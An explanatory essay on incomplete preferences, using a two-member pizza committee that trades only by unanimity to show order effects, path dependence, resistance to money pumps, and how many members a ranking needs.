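# Path dependence and order effects in agents that trade only by unanimity

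## Trading only when every member agrees

John and David share a pizza, and they trade it for another only if neither of them objects. Suppose they have anchovy and are offered mushroom. David prefers anchovy, so he refuses. If they had started with mushroom and been offered anchovy, John would have refused, because he prefers mushroom. They therefore keep whichever of the two pizzas they had first.

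Many agents trade only when every member agrees. In a market, goods change hands only when both people consent. Someone choosing a design for a building may care about cost, looks and fire safety, and may refuse any change that makes one of them worse. A *member* of an agent is any part whose consent a trade needs, whether that part is a person, a trader or one aim within a single mind (a "subagent"). Economists and philosophers study such agents under the heading of incomplete preferences. Two agents with the same members, starting point and offers can end up with different things just because the offers came in a different order.

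The pizza committee comes from *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who cast themselves as its members. Both rank sausage first and plain cheese last. In between, John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom.

### A gap is not a tie

Preferences are usually defined using one relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), an agent *prefers* A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is *indifferent* between them if both hold. If neither holds, the agent has a *preference gap* between A and B. An agent with at least one gap has *incomplete preferences*. The completeness axiom rules out gaps by requiring that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for every pair of options.

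For a committee, let A ≽ B mean that every member ranks A at least as high as B. The committee then prefers A to B when no member ranks A lower and at least one ranks it higher. It is indifferent only when every member is indifferent. It has a gap whenever one member ranks A higher and another ranks B higher, as with anchovy and mushroom, even if every member's own ranking is complete.

A gap differs from a tie, although you prefer neither option in either case. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley separates the two by making one option slightly better and checking whether you then prefer it. If you are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, adding a bill to one will make you prefer that pot, and removing a bill from it will make you prefer the other. Any improvement, however small, breaks indifference, but a gap can remain after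 a small improvement. For example, you may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you may still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg.

The test is a version of what Ruth Chang calls the Small-Improvement Argument. As Rabinowicz explains, she uses it to show that two very different items can be unequal in value even though neither is better. Chang argues that such items are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John and David swap pizzas only for ones they prefer, so their trades don't depend on whether she is right about this fourth relation.

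Pepperoni works as a sweetened version of mushroom for this committee, since both members prefer it to mushroom. If John and David were collectively indifferent between anchovy and mushroom, they would trade anchovy for pepperoni. They don't, because David prefers anchovy to pepperoni. Both would trade anchovy for sausage, though, so a large enough improvement can close the gap even when a small one doesn't, and a gap is therefore not a complete refusal to compare.

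Some gaps only mark a preference the agent has yet to work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incompleteness that reflection or more information would resolve in exactly one way from incompleteness that could be resolved in several ways or not at all. John and David's gap remains even though each knows exactly what he likes and neither has anything left to find out.

### The veto rule

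John and David follow the *veto rule*. They accept a trade only if it makes at least one member better off and no member worse off, and they judge each trade on its own, without looking ahead. In the terms above, they swap X for Y exactly when the committee prefers Y to X.

Under this rule, "no preference" means "keep what you have". John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), the post that started the present discussion, explicitly adopts this reading and contrasts it with indifference, where the agent will switch back and forth as long as switching is free. An outsider who saw the committee refuse to trade anchovy for mushroom might infer that it prefers anchovy, then infer the opposite after seeing it refuse the reverse trade on another evening. Both inferences are wrong, because the committee has no preference between the two and keeps whichever it already has.

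The published versions of the rule differ slightly. In *Why Subagents?*, a member blocks only trades that lower its own utility, so a swap that leaves everyone as well off as before can go through. In *Why Not Subagents?*, both members must strictly prefer the new topping. All the versions agree for John and David, whose rankings have no ties, but they can differ for other committees. Suppose one member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms. If both had to gain from every trade, they would never trade plain cheese for pepperoni, because the mushroom lover gains nothing from it. Under the veto rule stated above, they would make that trade.

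Economists already had a similar rule. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes Truman Bewley's *inertia* condition, under which a decision maker with incomplete preferences leaves a default option only for something it prefers to the default. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives a similar condition for a whole menu. The agent keeps what it has if it prefers nothing on the menu to it. Otherwise, it switches to an option that it prefers to what it has, and to which it prefers nothing else on the menu. There is also an empirical motive, since *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that Mandler used incomplete preferences in 2004 to explain why people stick with the status quo.

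In the menu version, the rule doesn't always determine a choice. Suppose John and David hold plain cheese and are offered mushroom and anchovy together. Both members prefer either one to plain cheese, but the committee prefers neither to the other, so the rule permits either choice. The same happens if they hold nothing and must pick one of the two. Something outside the rule has to decide, perhaps a coin toss or whoever speaks first. When offers arrive one at a time, the order of arrival decides.

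### Order, history and the form of an offer

If the committee starts with plain cheese and is offered mushroom before anchovy, it accepts mushroom and then refuses anchovy. If it is offered anchovy first, it accepts anchovy and then refuses mushroom. This is an *order effect*, in which the same offers in a different order lead to a different final state. Order effects are one kind of *path dependence*, which covers every case where the final state depends on the history of offers and trades, not only on the starting state and the set of options offered.

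The political scientist Scott Page makes a similar distinction in *Path Dependence* (2006). He reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order of past events matters, and coins "phat dependence" for those in which it matters only which events occurred. His example of the latter is the Polya urn. Someone draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour. The chance of red on the next draw then depends on how many reds have come up so far, not on when. In the pizza committee, order does matter, since reversing two offers is enough to change its dinner.

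Page also warns against confusing a process whose next outcome depends on the past with one whose long-run behaviour does. John and David are an example of the first kind if random offers keep coming forever and any topping may come up. Sooner or later they are offered sausage, they take it, and they never trade again. The order of offers affects what they eat along the way but not where they end up. It can have a lasting effect only if the offers stop early or no topping on the menu is everyone's first choice.

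A related term is *hysteresis*, which means that a system does not return to its earlier state when the cause that moved it goes away.

Much also depends on the form of the offers. An *open offer* lets the agent exchange whatever it holds for a named option, such as pepperoni. A *specific offer* names both sides, such as mushroom for pepperoni, so only someone who holds mushroom can accept it. *Why Not Subagents?* uses open offers. John and David get some number of chances, say three, to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one.

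If John trades alone under open offers, with his complete ranking, he finishes with the best topping among his starting pizza and everything on offer, whatever order the offers come in. This is because he takes each improvement and never trades for something worse. If two toppings tie for best, he might finish with either. An order effect between options that aren't tied therefore points to a gap in the agent's preferences.

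This inference fails when the offers are for specific swaps. Suppose John has cheese and gets two offers, one to swap cheese for mushroom and one to swap mushroom for pepperoni. If they come in that order, he ends with pepperoni. If they come in the reverse order, he has no mushroom to give when the pepperoni offer arrives, so that offer lapses and he ends with mushroom. The order of the offers decides the result even though his ranking has no gaps.

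The form of the offers also affects how badly the veto rule can go wrong. Call an option *undominated* if the agent prefers no other available option to it. Under open offers, the committee always finishes with an option that is undominated among its starting option and those it has seen. To see why, suppose it refused Y while holding S, and later finished with F. Every trade in between left each member at least as well off, so F is at least as good as S for everyone. If the committee preferred Y to F, it would also have preferred Y to S, and would have taken Y when offered. The committee also doesn't prefer any option it traded away to F, since it gave those options up only for something better.

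With specific offers this guarantee disappears. Suppose the committee holds mushroom and is offered a trade of mushroom for anchovy, then one of anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade, which rules out the second. They are left with mushroom, although accepting both trades would have brought them pepperoni, which both prefer. *Why Not Subagents?* gives another reason the form of the offers matters. If many vegetarians want to trade their sausage pizza for mushroom specifically, it makes sense for John and David to acquire a mushroom pizza that neither wants to eat. Members who judge each trade on its own will never do this when it means giving up something they like better.

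### Where the question came from

Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the 2019 post to dispute the familiar claim that any system which doesn't maximise a utility function must waste resources or be open to exploitation. A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that the agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher number. The numbers need not measure pleasure or any other feeling. In an example from *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), a shopper picks three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges were equally affordable. Any numbers that rank the chosen bundle higher and fit the shopper's other choices will do. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a function exists only if the preferences are complete and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C).

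John and David each have a utility function, but the committee has none. Wentworth and Lorell show this by trying to give the same number to any two options between which the committee has no preference. Mushroom and anchovy then get the same number, as do anchovy and pepperoni, so mushroom and pepperoni must too. Yet the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom. No number fits anchovy because, as in the sweetening test, pepperoni improves on mushroom without improving on anchovy.

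If there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, they always have a *completion*, which is a full ranking that keeps every existing preference and fills every gap. For these three toppings, ignoring ties, anchovy can go above pepperoni, between pepperoni and mushroom, or below mushroom. Each of these three completions has a utility function, but each also adds preferences that the committee doesn't have.

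The main example in *Why Subagents?* is weaker than this one. Its committee has the pepperoni lover and the mushroom lover choose among plain cheese, either topping alone, or both together. If cheese is assigned a utility of 0, each single topping 1 and the combination 2, the committee behaves exactly like a utility maximiser who won't swap equally valued pizzas without a small fee. The gap in the committee's preferences has no visible effect until the menu includes a slightly better mushroom pizza that the pepperoni lover still won't trade for. Wentworth's conclusion still holds, but the example needs a menu like John and David's to support it.

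His other example was the financial market, which he took as the standard case of a system that nobody can exploit. Past trades determine which traders are rich now, and a market with different rich traders will hold a different portfolio at the same prices. The distribution of wealth therefore acts as a hidden state. The market can't prefer one distribution to another, because no trader will agree to hand over his wealth for nothing. Economists make the same point when they say that a market has no "representative agent", meaning a single utility maximiser whose choices would match the market's.

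Wentworth generalized from these cases. He claimed that if an agent's preferences contain no cycles, they can be represented by a committee that trades only when every member agrees, where each member has a utility function. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is finite when there are finitely many options. John and David's committee needs two members. The claim is only about behaviour, so a person who chooses as a committee of three would doesn't necessarily have three separate parts in her mind.

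Thornley has since challenged the claim that Wentworth was arguing against more directly, reviewing the theorems usually cited for it and finding that none establishes it. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, takes completeness as an axiom and doesn't mention exploitation. Wentworth, meanwhile, moved toward the claim, and by 2023 he thought that members able to sign contracts in advance would do better to fill the gaps in their preferences.

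The dispute is largely about what counts as a loss. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each allowed by the agent's preferences, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it started with or could have had. Under the veto rule, John and David never end up worse off than they started, since they accept no trade that makes either of them worse off. They can still miss something better, as happened with the pepperoni. Even an agent that never loses may be open to *steering*, where someone who controls the offers chooses which final state it reaches without leaving it worse off than at the start.

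Is it irrational to end up with a different pizza because the offers came in a different order? Can the person who arranges the offers exploit this? How does an agent like this differ from one with circular preferences, which will pay at every step to get back to where it began?

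## A pizza committee and the order of its offers

*Why Not Subagents?* gives David and John a utility for each topping:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The veto rule uses only the order of the numbers within each column. If David's 3 for anchovy were 3.9, he would veto the same trades. The sizes of the numbers matter only for averages and gambles, as in the contract the two could sign before any offers come.

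Suppose they hold cheese, and open offers of mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni arrive once each. There are six possible orders:

| Order of offers | First offer | Second offer | Third offer | Dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni | Accept | John vetoes | Accept | Pepperoni |
| Mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy | Accept | Accept | John vetoes | Pepperoni |
| Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy | Accept | Both refuse | John vetoes | Pepperoni |
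| Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom | Accept | John vetoes | Both refuse | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni | Accept | David vetoes | David vetoes | Anchovy |
| Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom | Accept | David vetoes | David vetoes | Anchovy |

The committee eats anchovy only if it is offered first, because John blocks any switch to it from mushroom or pepperoni. Once the committee holds anchovy, David blocks any switch to the other two.

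The committee never ends up with mushroom, but offering it changes the odds of the other two pizzas. If only pepperoni and anchovy were on offer, there would be two possible orders, one ending with pepperoni and the other with anchovy. Adding mushroom gives the committee a second way to end up with pepperoni, because a committee that holds mushroom refuses anchovy but accepts pepperoni. If every order is equally likely, adding the mushroom offer lowers David's average utility from 2.5 to about 2.33 and raises John's from 2 to about 2.33.

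On any one of these evenings, the committee's trades are consistent with those of a single person with a complete ranking. In the four orders that end with pepperoni, it makes exactly the trades that John would make alone, and in the two that end with anchovy, it makes exactly the trades that David would make alone. An observer would have to compare evenings to see that the committee does not have such a ranking.

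Adding an open offer of sausage gives 24 possible orders of the offers, and the men end up with sausage in all of them. Both rank it first, so they accept it whatever they hold and refuse every later offer. They still have no preference between anchovy and mushroom, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but these gaps no longer affect what they eat.

### What the order can and cannot change

The pizza example generalizes to any committee that follows the veto rule, any starting option and any finite set of options, provided an open offer of each option arrives at least once.

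With finitely many options, the committee must eventually stop trading, even if the same offers keep coming forever. Every accepted trade raises at least one member's utility and lowers nobody's, so the members' total utility rises and the committee can never return to an option it has given up. Starting from cheese, John and David can make at most three trades, first to mushroom, then to pepperoni, and finally to sausage.

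As the earlier proof showed, the committee also ends with a choice that is undominated among its starting option and all the offers it received. Any option better than the final one would also have been better than whatever the committee held earlier, so the committee would have accepted it.

It follows that once the committee turns an option down, it will turn it down at every later point, because what it holds only gets better. A second round of the same offers would not change the outcome, and the committee does not need to remember what it has refused.

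The guarantee covers only toppings that were offered. In the random set-up of *Why Not Subagents?*, suppose the committee starts with cheese and gets three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. It then finishes with sausage about 49% of the time, pepperoni 23%, anchovy 17%, mushroom 10% and cheese 1%. It finishes with mushroom only when neither pepperoni nor sausage was offered.

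If the committee prefers nothing on offer to its starting option, it keeps that option whatever the order. Otherwise, its possible final states are exactly the undominated options that it prefers to the starting option. Every trade improves on the starting option and the last option the committee holds is undominated, so it can't finish anywhere else. It can reach any of these options if that option is offered first, since it will accept it and then refuse every other offer because it prefers nothing else to it. The order of offers therefore matters if and only if there is more than one such option.

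With cheese as the start and no sausage on offer, there are two, pepperoni and anchovy. With sausage on offer there is one.

The starting option can also remove the order effect. Suppose John and David begin with mushroom and are offered anchovy and pepperoni. Both toppings are undominated, but the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom and doesn't prefer anchovy to mushroom, so it eats pepperoni in either order. If they began with cheese and a friend gave them a free mushroom pizza before the first offer, the order would stop mattering and David would lose his chance of anchovy. He would still accept the gift under the veto rule, since he prefers mushroom to cheese and the rule doesn't take later offers into account.

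This also explains why the order of offers doesn't affect what John ends up with when he trades alone. A complete ranking without ties has exactly one best option in a finite set, so he always ends up with that option. This requires the set of offers to be fixed. If the shop closes after two of the three offers, what John eats may depend on which two came first, but only because he has then seen a different set of toppings.

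A committee can have many gaps and still show no order effect, as John and David do once sausage is on the menu. If the offers used to test an agent include a clear favourite, the tester can't learn anything about the agent's gaps from the option it ends up with.

### Why the form of the offers matters

An open offer of pepperoni is a set of specific offers, one for each pizza the committee might hold. The proof that the final state is undominated uses all of them, because it assumes that the committee could have taken the better option whatever it held at the time.

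That step fails when an offer is specific, so the committee could get stuck with mushroom when pepperoni was available only in exchange for anchovy. Trading still stops, because each completed trade improves on the last. But the possible final states now depend on which swaps are available as well as on the committee's preferences.

*Why Not Subagents?* suggests a repair in which each member judges a pizza by what it will probably lead to, rather than by how much he would enjoy eating it. The mushroom pizza that the vegetarians want would then be worth a lot. But these values change over time. The mushroom pizza becomes worth less as the last chances to trade approach, and its value drops at once if the members learn that few vegetarians are coming. The members then have no fixed table of utilities like the one above, and they no longer follow the veto rule, which does not depend on what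 might happen later.

### How many members does a ranking need?

So far we have started with the members and derived their shared preferences. We can also start with a ranking that has gaps and ask how large a committee it would take to produce it.

Dushnik and Miller (1941) answered this in the mathematics paper *Partially Ordered Sets*, which doesn't mention preferences or committees. A *partial order* is a transitive relation with no cycles that may leave some pairs unranked. When several complete rankings of the same options have no ties, the comparisons on which they all agree always form a partial order. The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of such rankings that produce it.

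They also proved that every partial order has such a committee. For any unranked pair, one completion puts the first option higher and another puts the second higher. The committee includes both completions for every such pair. All members agree on the existing preferences, because completions keep them. At least two members disagree on each unranked pair, so it stays unranked. If there are finitely many options, there are finitely many unranked pairs and so finitely many members.

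This method usually produces more members than necessary. John and David's ranking has two gaps, so the method would produce four members, but the utility table shows that two are enough. One is too few because a complete ranking has no gaps, so the dimension is two.

Dushnik and Miller found that two members are enough exactly when the pairs the committee leaves unranked can form a partial order of their own. For the pizzas, those pairs are anchovy with mushroom and anchovy with pepperoni. Placing anchovy above both, and keeping the rankings the committee already agrees on, gives David's ranking, which from worst to best is cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy, sausage. Placing anchovy below both gives John's ranking, which is cheese, anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni, sausage.

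An observer who knew only the committee's preferences, and that it had two members without ties, could work out both members' full rankings. Someone must rank mushroom above anchovy, and since everyone ranks pepperoni above mushroom, his ranking must be John's. Someone must also rank anchovy above pepperoni, and for the same reason his ranking must be David's.

Other rankings need more members. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) gives a ranking of six options that three utility functions can represent but two can't. The paper's options are abstract, but we can treat them as pizzas. Three have a single topping (pepperoni, mushroom or olives), and the other three each have a different pair of these toppings. The committee prefers each two-topping pizza to either of its toppings alone, and has no other preferences. Three members are enough if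 each wants a different topping and is indifferent to the other two.

An argument from Dushnik and Miller shows why two members are too few. The committee has no preference between pepperoni alone and mushroom with olives, so some member must rank pepperoni alone higher. Likewise, some member must rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives, and some member must rank olives alone above pepperoni with mushroom. No member can hold two of these three rankings, so the committee needs at least three members. Suppose Anna ranks pepperoni alone above mushroom with olives, and mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives. Like every member, she ranks mushroom with olives at least as high as mushroom alone, and pepperoni with olives at least as high as pepperoni alone. She would then have to rank pepperoni alone above itself, which is impossible.

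The same argument works for any larger number of toppings, if the menu has every pizza with one topping and every pizza with all but one. With a hundred toppings, the menu has two hundred pizzas and the committee has a hundred members. Candeal shows that with infinitely many options, a ranking of this kind has no finite committee.

Dimension counts how many separate points of view it takes to explain the gaps. It doesn't measure how much the order of offers matters, because the possible final states depend on what is on the menu and where the committee starts. Two members who rank ten pizzas in exactly opposite orders, all above cheese, can finish with any of the ten. But the three topping lovers have no order effect if someone also offers them a pizza with all three toppings.

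### Is it the members or the veto?

*Why Subagents?* uses this mathematics to motivate a broad hypothesis, that human behaviour in most situations approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers. It offers this as a theoretical basis for the idea that people have inner parts with competing wants. One objection is that the mathematical results come almost entirely from the unanimity requirement rather than from the presence of several parts.

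John and David can test this by keeping their tastes and changing their rule. All six orders of mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni end with anchovy if only David's consent counts, and with pepperoni if only John's does. All six also end with pepperoni if they add up their utilities and accept any trade that raises the total, since pepperoni totals 5, anchovy 4 and mushroom 3. The two members still disagree under each of these rules, but the order of the offers no longer affects the result.

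Now suppose that a trade goes through whenever either of them wants it. If the offers come in the order pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, they take the pepperoni, then David insists on anchovy, then John insists on mushroom. They end up with mushroom, which both like less than pepperoni. If offers of anchovy and mushroom keep alternating, they will swap forever. So without the veto, trading is no longer guaranteed to stop, or to end in an undominated state even when every offer is open.

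The objection also applies to minds, because their parts might outvote each other, override each other or take turns in charge. None of these arrangements gives every part a veto. A reader commenting on *Why Subagents?* suggested a looser version, in which only some parts are strong enough to block a given decision. Considering only those parts, the mind resembles a unanimous committee, though the reader admitted that this was "a little handwavy".

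The looser version allows cycles because it drops the assumption, used in the proofs above, that the same members hold a veto over every trade. Suppose that only David is strong enough to matter when the choice is whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, and only John is when the choice is whether to swap back. Each decision is unanimous among those who count, yet the pair keep swapping back and forth. A defender of the model therefore has to specify which parts can block which trades before seeing what the person does.

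A gap can also arise without several members. Someone may have no preference between two flats because she has seen only one, hasn't had time to compare them, or has compared them carefully and neither seems better. If she keeps whichever flat she has, she will trade as a committee would. But this is weak evidence that she has inner parts, because Dushnik and Miller's theorem shows that every finite partial order has a matching committee, whatever produced the order.

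Her gap also doesn't determine what she will do. She might treat the lack of a preference as permission to swap rather than as a reason to keep her pizza. If she has the preferences that John and David share, she would then accept every trade except those to a pizza she likes less, just as the two men do when either of them can insist on a trade. Two agents with the same gaps can therefore trade differently, and only the one who keeps her pizza when she has no preference has the guarantees of the veto rule.

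The committee model does rule out cycles, though. No committee of any size that follows the veto rule will trade pepperoni for anchovy, anchovy for mushroom, and then mushroom for pepperoni. Each trade would have to raise the members' total utility, yet the last would have to return it to its starting level.

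## A trader with circular preferences

A trader prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. She starts with X. A dealer offers her Y in exchange for X and $1, and she accepts because the swap is worth more than $1 to her. She then pays $1 to swap Y for Z, and another $1 to swap Z for X. She now has what she started with and $3 less. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can repeat the three trades until she runs out of money.

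In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy traces this argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. In their example, Mr. S. prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a dean who charges $20 for each change of contract, or $60 for the three changes that complete the cycle.

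Circular preferences can have fairly sensible causes. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, and when he can't taste a difference he prefers less sugar. He therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But he has a sweet tooth and can taste the difference between one lump and three, so he prefers three lumps to one.

If X, Y and Z are all available at once, the trader prefers another option to whichever one it picks, so every option is dominated. John and David never have this problem with a finite menu, because at least one pizza on it is always undominated.

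### Foresight and memory

The dealer's scheme works because the trader judges each offer on its own. Suppose instead that she knows exactly three offers are coming, and in what order. She can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with X and $3 less. She prefers Y to X even after paying $1 for it, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer saves her. The dealer first offers to let her keep X and end the trading for $1. If she refuses, he offers her Z for X at no charge, and if she refuses that, he offers her Y for X at no charge. She reasons backwards:

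1. At the last offer she would take Y, which she prefers to X.
2. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her Y. She prefers Z, so she would accept the second offer.
3. Refusing the first offer would therefore get her Z. She prefers X to Z even with a dollar gone, so she pays the dollar.

She could have kept X for nothing by refusing all three trades. Gustafsson argues that with more such rounds she would pay over $1,000,000 in total, provided that her preference between two options stays the same when the same small sum is added to both.

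She might escape the pump by using her memory. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that even Gustafsson's far-sighted agents judge a choice only by what can still happen. A trader who also considers what has already happened can refuse the trade that would complete the pump, but she will sometimes turn down an option she prefers to the one she holds. John and David don't need this defence, and they would also refuse to pay a fee to keep their own pizza, since paying would make them both worse off.

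### Why the committee can't be pumped this way

John and David can't trade their way back to the pizza they started with, because the sum of their utilities rises with every trade. The argument still works when trades cost money, as long as a state includes both the pizza and how much money each man has left. Returning to the same pizza with less money would lower both men's utilities, which can't happen if no trade lowers either man's utility.

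Suppose each point in the pizza table is worth $2 to each man, and a dealer charges each of them $1 per trade. Both will pay to trade cheese for mushroom, mushroom for pepperoni, and pepperoni for sausage. This costs each man $3, the same as one lap costs the circular trader. But then they stop, with a pizza they both consider well worth the money. Sausage is worth four points more than cheese to each man, so neither will pay more than $8 in total, however the dealer arranges the trades.

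The sum doesn't require a common scale for the two men's utilities. If we doubled all of John's numbers, the total would still rise with every trade. The men also don't have to know or care about the total.

### A number that rises without being a goal

*Why Subagents?* calls a ranking of this sort a *weak utility function*. It assigns each option a number so that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, the preferred one has the higher number. With an ordinary utility function, the agent must also prefer whichever of two options has the higher number.

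Any finite set of preferences without cycles has a weak utility function. You can build one by giving the number 1 to an option the agent doesn't prefer to any other, then repeatedly giving the next number to an unnumbered option that the agent prefers only to options already numbered. For the pizzas, cheese comes first. Either mushroom or anchovy can come second, because the agent prefers each only to cheese. The procedure fails only if the remaining options contain a cycle, as the circular trader's do. Y would need a higher number than X, Z a higher number than Y, and X a higher number than Z.

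The sum of John and David's utilities is another weak utility function, since it agrees with every preference the committee has. But the committee doesn't maximize this sum, because David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, which would raise it from 4 to 5.

We could try to fix this by weighting the members differently. If we count David's utility three times and John's once, anchovy scores 10 and pepperoni 9. Maximizing the new total no longer requires the swap that David vetoes, but it now requires swapping pepperoni for anchovy, which John vetoes. Both totals agree with every preference the committee has, and they rank anchovy and pepperoni differently because the committee has no preference between them. Wentworth objects that weak utility treats this missing preference as a hidden one that we haven't discovered yet.

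### Telling the two agents apart

Someone who sees only a few trades could think both agents are inconsistent. John and David, acting as one agent, keep anchovy when offered mushroom one day and keep mushroom when offered anchovy the next. The circular trader gives up X for Y on Monday and has X again by Wednesday, although she could have kept Y.

Small payments separate them. Take two options, A and B, and offer each swap twice, once for a fee of ten cents and once with a bonus of ten cents. For a committee, every member pays the fee or receives the bonus. If the sums are small compared with any preferences the agent has, the answers are:

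| Between A and B, the agent | Pays to swap A for B | Pays to swap B for A | Accepts a bonus to swap A for B | Accepts a bonus to swap B for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Is indifferent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a gap and follows the veto rule | No | No | No | No |

With anchovy and mushroom, John and David give the answers in the last row. The circular trader gives the answers in the first row for every pair, just as someone with an ordinary ranking would. The tester therefore has to try all three pairs to find that she pays to go from X to Y, from Y to Z, and from Z back to X.

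A refusal to swap for ten cents could also be due to laziness. *Why Not Subagents?* allows an indifferent agent a small "bid/ask spread", meaning that it needs some minimum incentive to trade. A tester can measure this spread by offering to swap one mushroom pizza for an identical one. If John and David will make that swap for a dollar, but won't swap mushroom for anchovy for the same amount, laziness doesn't explain their refusal.

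Changing tastes can also look like a cycle. A commenter on the forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* imagines preferring a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and paying $1 to swap every Saturday and every Monday. He keeps paying forever, but he gets the shirt he wants each time. A test for circular preferences should therefore fix the day, for example by offering him trades between tickets for the shirt he will wear next Monday. If he swaps a red ticket for a yellow one, swaps the yellow one for a green one, and then pays $1 to get the red one back, he has lost a dollar and will still wear the red shirt on Monday.

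### Loops that include a step nobody agreed to

John and David can still end up in a cycle if someone else changes which pizza they have. Suppose a thief takes their pepperoni pizza every night and leaves a mushroom one, and a dealer then offers to swap it back for $1 from each man. Both accept, because pepperoni is worth $2 more than mushroom to each of them. Every night they end up with the pizza they started with and $1 less each.

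The loss comes entirely from the theft, which costs each man $2 worth of pizza. The trade they agree to recovers $1 of that, so refusing it would leave them worse off.

The same holds for any loop. Over a full circuit, a member's utility from the pizzas must return to its starting value, so if one step raises it, another must lower it. Under the veto rule he would have refused the step that lowered it, so that step must have happened without his consent, for example through theft or a majority vote. The steps he agreed to never lower his utility, even after fees, so he can't lose more over the whole loop than he lost in the steps he didn't agree to.

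Circular preferences have a close parallel in physics. Moving an electron between two points in a static electric field takes the same energy by every route, so a round trip takes none overall. Physicists call such a field *conservative* and can assign each point a number, the potential, much as a utility function assigns a number to each option. A changing magnetic field produces an electric field that is not conservative, and a charge can gain energy from it on every lap. The trader's circular preferences are like this second field, and the dealer collects the gain from each cycle of trades.

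Each committee member gives every pizza a fixed value, the equivalent of a potential. For David, the difference between mushroom and pepperoni is one point, whatever pizzas came in between. Where the committee stops depends on the path, because on some routes a member vetoes the next trade.

### When the same place counts as two states

In some cases an agent seems to reverse its preference because an observer can't see everything that has changed. *Why Subagents?* gives the example of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has just come from Washington, DC, but Boston to New York if he has just come from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits New York into two states, one for each route. The difference between them is the traveller's *hidden state*, which changes with his choices but can't be seen by someone who knows only which city he is in.

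In general, we split a state whenever the agent's later preferences depend on how it got there, and keep splitting until they depend only on the current state. The agent may then have no preference between two states that look the same from outside. Wentworth says this of the two New Yorks, since no trade leads directly from one to the other. The lack of preference requires splitting Boston by route as well. With only one Boston, the traveller would prefer New York reached from Washington over Boston, and Boston over New York reached from Philadelphia, so by transitivity he would prefer the first New York to the second.

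In a market, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth. A trade with an outsider may allow several ways to divide the gains and costs among the traders inside the market. Wentworth's market accepts the trade if at least one of these leaves no trader worse off. A market could therefore return to the same prices without returning to the same state, because different people would be rich.

But if we can always split a state by its history, we can split X too. The trader's options become "X at the start", "X after one lap", "X after two laps", and so on, and likewise for Y and Z. Each trade now takes her to a new state, which she prefers to the one before. Her preferences contain no cycle, and we can give her a utility that rises with every trade, but she still loses $3 a lap. The proof that the committee must stop trading doesn't apply to her, because it requires a finite number of states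 and she now has infinitely many.

A finite number of splits is enough to remove the cycle. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) shows how to remove it by splitting a single option according to the alternative it is compared with. For the trader, this gives a ranking, from best to worst, of "X when the alternative is Z", Z, Y, and "X when the alternative is Y". The same method works on any cycle, so if options can be split this way, a ban on cyclic preferences rules nothing out.

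### Broome's limit on splitting

The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering. If we split "home" into a cowardly version and an innocent one, the cycle disappears and Maurice seems reasonable.

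Broome, as Filipović reports him, answers that we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If turning down the mountains really is cowardly, Maurice may count staying home as two different outcomes, depending on whether he turned down the mountains to do it. Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return but whose feelings about Fiat shares depend on which other shares are on offer. On Broome's principle, getting Fiat shares is the same outcome whichever other shares are on offer, unless that difference gives Herb a reason to prefer one case to the other.

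The circular trader is in Herb's position if the laps matter to her only because of what they cost. "X after one lap" is then just X, so she has returned to where she started and lost $3. The traveller has good reason to care about the difference between the two New Yorks if the longer journey from Washington leaves him too tired to go on to Boston, but not if the only difference is the name of the last station. In the market, each trader clearly has good reason to care how much of the wealth is his.

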